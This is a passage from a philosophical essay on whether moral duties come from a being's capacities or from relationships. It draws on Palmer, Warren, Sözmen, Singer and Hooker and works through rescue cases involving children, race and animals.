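The islanders' duty to the refugees and their loyalty to one another come from different sources, and several philosophers divide morality as a whole in a similar way. In their view, a being's capacities determine whether it counts morally and what nobody may do to it, while relationships give particular people further duties towards it. Relationships then have to explain why a mother may prefer her son, but not why nobody may exclude a race.

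### A stray dog and a wild deer

Palmer (2011), in *Animal Ethics in Context*, takes this approach to animals. She finds it very plausible that animals matter because they can feel pain, but thinks that philosophers who look only at capacities have too narrow a view of what people owe animals. Her book opens with two cases, which Hedberg retells in *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition*. In 2007 thousands of wildebeest drowned while crossing the Mara River in Kenya, and nobody thought the tourists watching should have helped. But when a family in Buckinghamshire neglected 146 horses, ponies and donkeys, 32 of which died, people were quick to condemn the family. Wildebeest can suffer as horses can, so a difference in capacities does not explain these reactions.

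Palmer (2015), in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, explains unequal special duties by distinguishing harm from a failure to assist. Harming an animal makes it worse off than it would have been without the person who harmed it, while failing to assist it leaves it as it was. Palmer holds that, other things being equal, nobody may harm a sentient animal, but that there is no general duty to assist one. On her account, duties to assist come from a shared history, especially when people have deliberately made an animal dependent on them. She compares this to parents' special duty to their own child.

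Suppose a walker finds a starving stray dog and a starving deer in a hard winter. She must not drive either away from food or shoot at them for fun. People bred the dog's ancestors to depend on them, and an owner probably abandoned it, so people owe it help. The deer has lived independently, and nobody caused its hunger. The walker may feed it, but on Palmer's view she does nothing wrong if she walks on. If a new housing estate had cut the deer off from its winter feeding ground, people would owe it help too.

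It is less clear why *this* walker should help the dog, since she did not abandon it. Palmer recognises the problem and gives the example of a sick feral cat whose ancestor was abandoned several generations earlier. Sözmen (2015), in *Relations and Moral Obligations towards Other Animals*, discusses another of her examples, in which a breeder leaves unwanted kittens in a dumpster. Palmer thinks that a passer-by has a weak reason to help them, because people in general benefit from breeding cats. Sözmen objects that an alien who found the kittens would then have no duty to help, even if it were morally superior to us. Palmer can at least say that the alien must not harm them, so the kittens have some standing that does not depend on relationships.

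MacClellan (2013), in *What the Wild Things Are*, questions whether the difference is historical, because wild animals generally have certain capacities that domesticated ones lack. For example, a deer can usually find its own food in winter, while a dog often cannot. That could explain why the dog needs more help, but to explain why people in particular owe it that help, Palmer needs the fact that people bred dogs to depend on them.

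Palmer's view faces a more serious problem when applied to human beings. She denies that people have general duties to assist even one another. She thinks we have to help distant strangers because social and economic connections now link virtually everyone, and benefit some people while causing others to suffer. The shipwrecked islanders grew up in the wider world, so perhaps they still have such connections. But their great-grandchildren, born on the island, would have no more duty to rescue the refugees than to free a deer from a snowdrift, though it would still be wrong for them to fire on the boat.

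Hedberg makes this objection with two other cases. A child drowning in a pond many centuries ago had a claim to a passer-by's help, although no global community existed. And if we discovered starving people on Venus and could easily feed them, we would have some duty to do so. Hedberg therefore proposes a "Gradient View", on which everyone has a weak duty to assist any being with the relevant capacities when its need is great and helping requires little sacrifice. The duty is stronger the closer our relationship with the being and the more responsible we are for its situation. *Relationality* (2023), a chapter of a book on wild animals, also rejects the argument that we have no duty to assist beings with whom we have no earlier entanglements.

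The Gradient View is an improvement, because it requires the islanders' descendants to launch their boats. It also requires the walker to feed the deer if she easily can, a result Palmer wanted to avoid. But Palmer suggests that a virtuous person would kill a fatally injured squirrel to end its pain, and a weak duty explains this better than virtue without any duty.

### Warren's seven principles

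The American philosopher Mary Anne Warren combined capacities and relationships in *Moral Status* (1997). The blog post *Warren's Multi-criterial theory of moral status* sets out her seven principles, of which the first three depend on intrinsic properties and the other four on relations:

1. **Respect for life:** nobody may harm a living organism without a good reason.
2. **Anti-cruelty:** nobody may kill sentient beings or make them suffer, unless this is the only feasible way to achieve something important to beings with stronger status.
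3. **Agent's rights:** moral agents have full and equal basic rights, including rights to life and liberty.
4. **Human rights:** human beings who are sentient but are not moral agents have the same rights, within the limits of their capacities.
5. **Ecology:** living things, species and habitats that are important to an ecosystem may have stronger status than their own properties would give them.
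6. **Interspecific communities:** animals that belong to a community with human beings also have stronger status than their own properties would give them.
7. **Transitivity of respect:** moral agents should, where they can, respect the status that others ascribe to things.

Warren has two ways of preventing relations from lowering anyone's standing. Her principles about ecosystems and mixed communities can only strengthen status, so a wild dog loses no status by living outside a household. Each relational principle is also limited by the principles before it. When a slave trader says that a girl is property, Warren's seventh principle requires others to give his reasons a fair hearing, but they can reject any view that is cruel or incompatible with someone's rights. The girl's mother has those rights as a moral agent, and the girl's newborn brother has them under the fourth principle, although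 he is not yet an agent.

The blog post suggests that the ecological principle can also lower an animal's status, for example if people regard it as vermin. Warren's wording of the principle does not support this, and adding it would be dangerous, since racists have often called people vermin.

Warren makes relationships part of moral status itself, whereas Palmer uses them only to explain special duties. On Warren's view, a family's dog has higher status than a stray with the same capacities. It seems better to say that the two dogs have equal standing and that the family owes more to its own. If relationships raised status, people could raise the status of some human beings by admitting them to a close community. Metz's theory faces the same problem if actual communion raises status. Warren avoids it because her sixth principle covers only non-human members, and human beings already have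 equal rights. Her principles therefore protect people of every race, but they do not determine which of two children with equal rights a parent should save.

### When extra duties become excuses

Sözmen warns that appealing to relationships to justify extra duties to some animals can lead people to deny their duties to others. Someone who rightly thinks that she owes more to her own dog may conclude that a starving deer is no concern of hers. Sözmen quotes Palmer's remark that "What goes on in the wild is not our moral business". She also criticises what she calls "grandmother ethics". This is the attitude, which people have also taken towards poverty, that some suffering is simply a fact of life and only immature people protest against it.

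Sözmen's alternative draws on Levinas and on the philosopher Martin Buber, who also thought that people become moral agents through their relations with others. Buber contrasted treating another being as an "It", an object with certain qualities, with addressing it as a "You", to whose situation one must respond. Sözmen concludes that our encounters with others make us responsible, but that our relationships with them do not determine what we owe them. A relationship may add to what someone owes, and may decide which of two comparable needs they should meet, but it cannot cancel the claim of a being outside it. If someone cannot meet that claim, this is a tragedy, and they should not dismiss the claim as none of their concern.

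A parent who saves her own child instead of another does not break this rule, because she still owes the other child as much as before. A father who says he can't give to famine relief because his own children come first does break it, unless they need the money for something important. Sözmen regards having children and forming exclusive friendships as moral choices, because relationships use up time and money that could have met other people's needs. She does not work out how much parents may spend on their own children before their preference for them becomes an excuse for neglecting others.

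### Treating human beings differently in law

Equal moral standing does not require identical laws for humans and animals. In the United States, researchers normally need a human subject's informed consent, but they may harm an animal if the experiment requires it and is expected to produce useful enough knowledge. The philosophers John Basl and Gina Schouten argue that the state isn't entitled to prohibit everything that is wrong. For example, even if infidelity is wrong, that alone doesn't entitle the state to force people to be faithful. In their view, a coercive law must either be democratically authorised or help protect citizens' ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life.

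Protecting all human research subjects has broad support, but ending animal experiments has much less. Humans who cannot form an idea of a good life are relatives of citizens who can, so protecting everyone may be an effective way to protect those citizens from abuse. Someone can therefore defend a legal difference between humans and animals without claiming that humans have higher moral standing, although this defense does not show that animal experiments are morally right.

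Another argument is that we know more about human minds than about animal ones. When a relative is unconscious, we ask whether he would have wanted doctors to keep him alive, but we rarely have any idea whether a cat has such a preference. A rescuer who has to choose quickly between a human and a dog cannot test what either is capable of, and may reasonably assume that the human has more to lose.

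A segregationist could try to adapt both arguments, but the case for limited species partiality does not extend to race. The reason is what people of every race are capable of, not how they are related to the majority. White majorities in the American South supported segregation for decades, and before that the law denied citizenship to enslaved people and their families. But Black people could form their own ideas of a good life whether or not the law called them citizens, and segregation restricted their freedom to pursue them, so majority support was not enough to make it legitimate. A white doctor might also claim to understand white patients' pain better, but he can ask his Black patients how much pain they are in.

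### Testing partial rules impartially

Brad Hooker, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, distinguishes three questions about whether morality is impartial: whether people apply rules impartially, whether impartial benevolence should guide their decisions directly, and whether the rules themselves can be justified from an impartial standpoint. A social worker who punishes strangers for neglecting their children but overlooks the same neglect by a friend is applying a rule unfairly. She could apply that rule impartially even though it tells parents to look after their *own* children.

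Applying rules impartially cannot rule out racism, because a judge can apply a segregation law with perfect consistency. Using impartial benevolence as a direct guide to action would exclude racial preference, but it might also forbid a mother from saving her son before a stranger's child. Hooker instead assesses the rules themselves impartially, and he thinks the best ones leave considerable room for partiality.

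Singer proposes a similar test in *Outsiders*, asking whether an impartial perspective can justify accepting a special duty. He draws on R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism, in which people follow familiar principles in everyday life but step back at calmer moments to ask whether those principles do the most good. Singer accepts that a mother at the water's edge would have "one thought too many" if she considered the general benefits of parental love, but says that a philosopher who never steps back to consider such questions thinks too little.

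Parents' preference for their own children passes Singer's test because children usually do better with loving parents than with paid carers, and because parents' attachment is very hard to suppress. Some early kibbutzim, socialist collectives in Israel, raised children together in a separate house and discouraged parents from showing special affection, but mothers crept in at night to hold their sleeping children. Friendship passes too, because few people can live happily without it. So does gratitude, because it encourages cooperation, which benefits everyone. A distant cousin who suddenly asks for a loan has no special claim unless relatives in that society regularly support one another, as they do in parts of rural India.

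Preference for compatriots is harder to justify. Singer considers Goodin's argument that it is efficient for each state to look after its own people, much as each hospital patient should have a particular doctor. He replies that this works only if states have enough resources to care for their people. A thousand dollars can do far more good in a very poor country than in a rich one.

Racial preference fails the test. Singer points out that it has contributed to some of the worst crimes in history and done little good in return. It can also be reduced, as desegregation in the American South showed, but this point is no more decisive here than it was for Slote's theory. A stronger reason is that if everyone, white or Black, were allowed to rescue their own race first, no additional lives would be saved, and members of a minority race would have fewer people to rescue them. Black solidarity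 that protects people from discrimination can pass the same test.

Singer also thinks parents may favour their children only as far as the benefits of family life require. They should meet their children's needs and make them feel loved, but need not buy them everything they ask for. Singer therefore answers the father who refuses to support famine relief much more clearly than Sözmen does.

None of these philosophers discusses all three rescue cases, but their principles suggest the following answers:

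| View | Own child or stranger's child | Own race or another race | Human or dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer | Own child, because parents have special duties | Race gives no reason to choose | Depends on the rescuer's ties; capacities do not create a duty to assist |
| Warren | Equal rights; the choice needs a further principle | Equal rights; race gives no reason to choose | Human, who has stronger rights |
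| Sözmen | Own child, if the needs are comparable | Race gives no reason to choose | Need comes first; a close tie may add weight |
| Singer and Hooker | Own child, under a rule with an impartial justification | No justified rule favours one's own race | Human, if the human has more to lose |

### The price of dividing the work

The arbitrariness objection has much less force against these views, because they do not claim that every felt tie justifies favouring someone. But they rule out racial exclusion through their impartial part. Without that part, Palmer could not say that the slave trader wrongs a girl with whom he has no history, and Singer could not count the interests of the people whom a racial preference leaves out. A relational theorist who adopts such a view therefore has to give up using ties to explain who counts at all.

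She loses less if she only wants to say that relationships are a real source of duties, which Palmer's view allows. On that view, a parent's responsibility for her child is itself a reason to help him, and the impartial part of the theory limits what she may do to others. On Singer's view, special duties depend on the good that comes from accepting them. If children did just as well in communal nurseries, and parents did not mind, his case for parental preference would be much weaker. Most parents would think they still owed something special to their own children. Palmer's kind of view fits this conviction better, and it can rule out racial exclusion as firmly as Singer's does.

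### Learning impartiality from other people

A relational theorist can reply that impartiality itself depends on relationships. Nobody is born with a principle of equality; a child learns that other people matter by living with them, and learns to share because her parents love her brother too. Held and Noddings both thought that justice or moral duty depends in this way on earlier experiences of care. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh go further and describe the properties that supposedly give beings moral status as products of our interactions with others.

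This is probably how people become impartial, but it does not justify impartiality. A boy who grows up in a slaveholding family also learns his morality from people who love him. They may teach him to be fair to other white people and to treat Black people as property. If learning a principle through good relationships were enough to justify it, he would be as justified as a child whose parents were abolitionists. To say that he learned the wrong lesson, we have to judge the lesson's content. If someone grew up with almost no human contact and worked out from books that race does not affect a person's moral claims, she would be right, even though no loving relationship had taught her.

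The theorist could answer that relationships also sustain impartiality. Samuel Parr, who preached against Godwin's theory, argued that people's strongest and most lasting passions are for those close to them, not for humanity as a whole. If so, a society that wants its members to respect strangers should probably encourage friendships between people of different races instead of relying on principles alone. That is a good practical reason to care about relationships, but it concerns what motivates people. The girl at the slave auction has the same claim on a shopkeeper who feels no motivation to respect it.

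A better reply draws on Scanlon's theory, which bases right and wrong on justification. Justifying oneself *to* someone is a relation, and a relational theorist could say that this relation, rather than a property, is the basis of equality. But it then has to hold between the trader and the girl before they have met, whether or not he cares about her or recognises her as a person. It also has to hold between any other two people, whatever their race. The theorist has then described the impartial part in relational terms, and she still needs to appeal to particular ties to explain why a mother may save her own child first.
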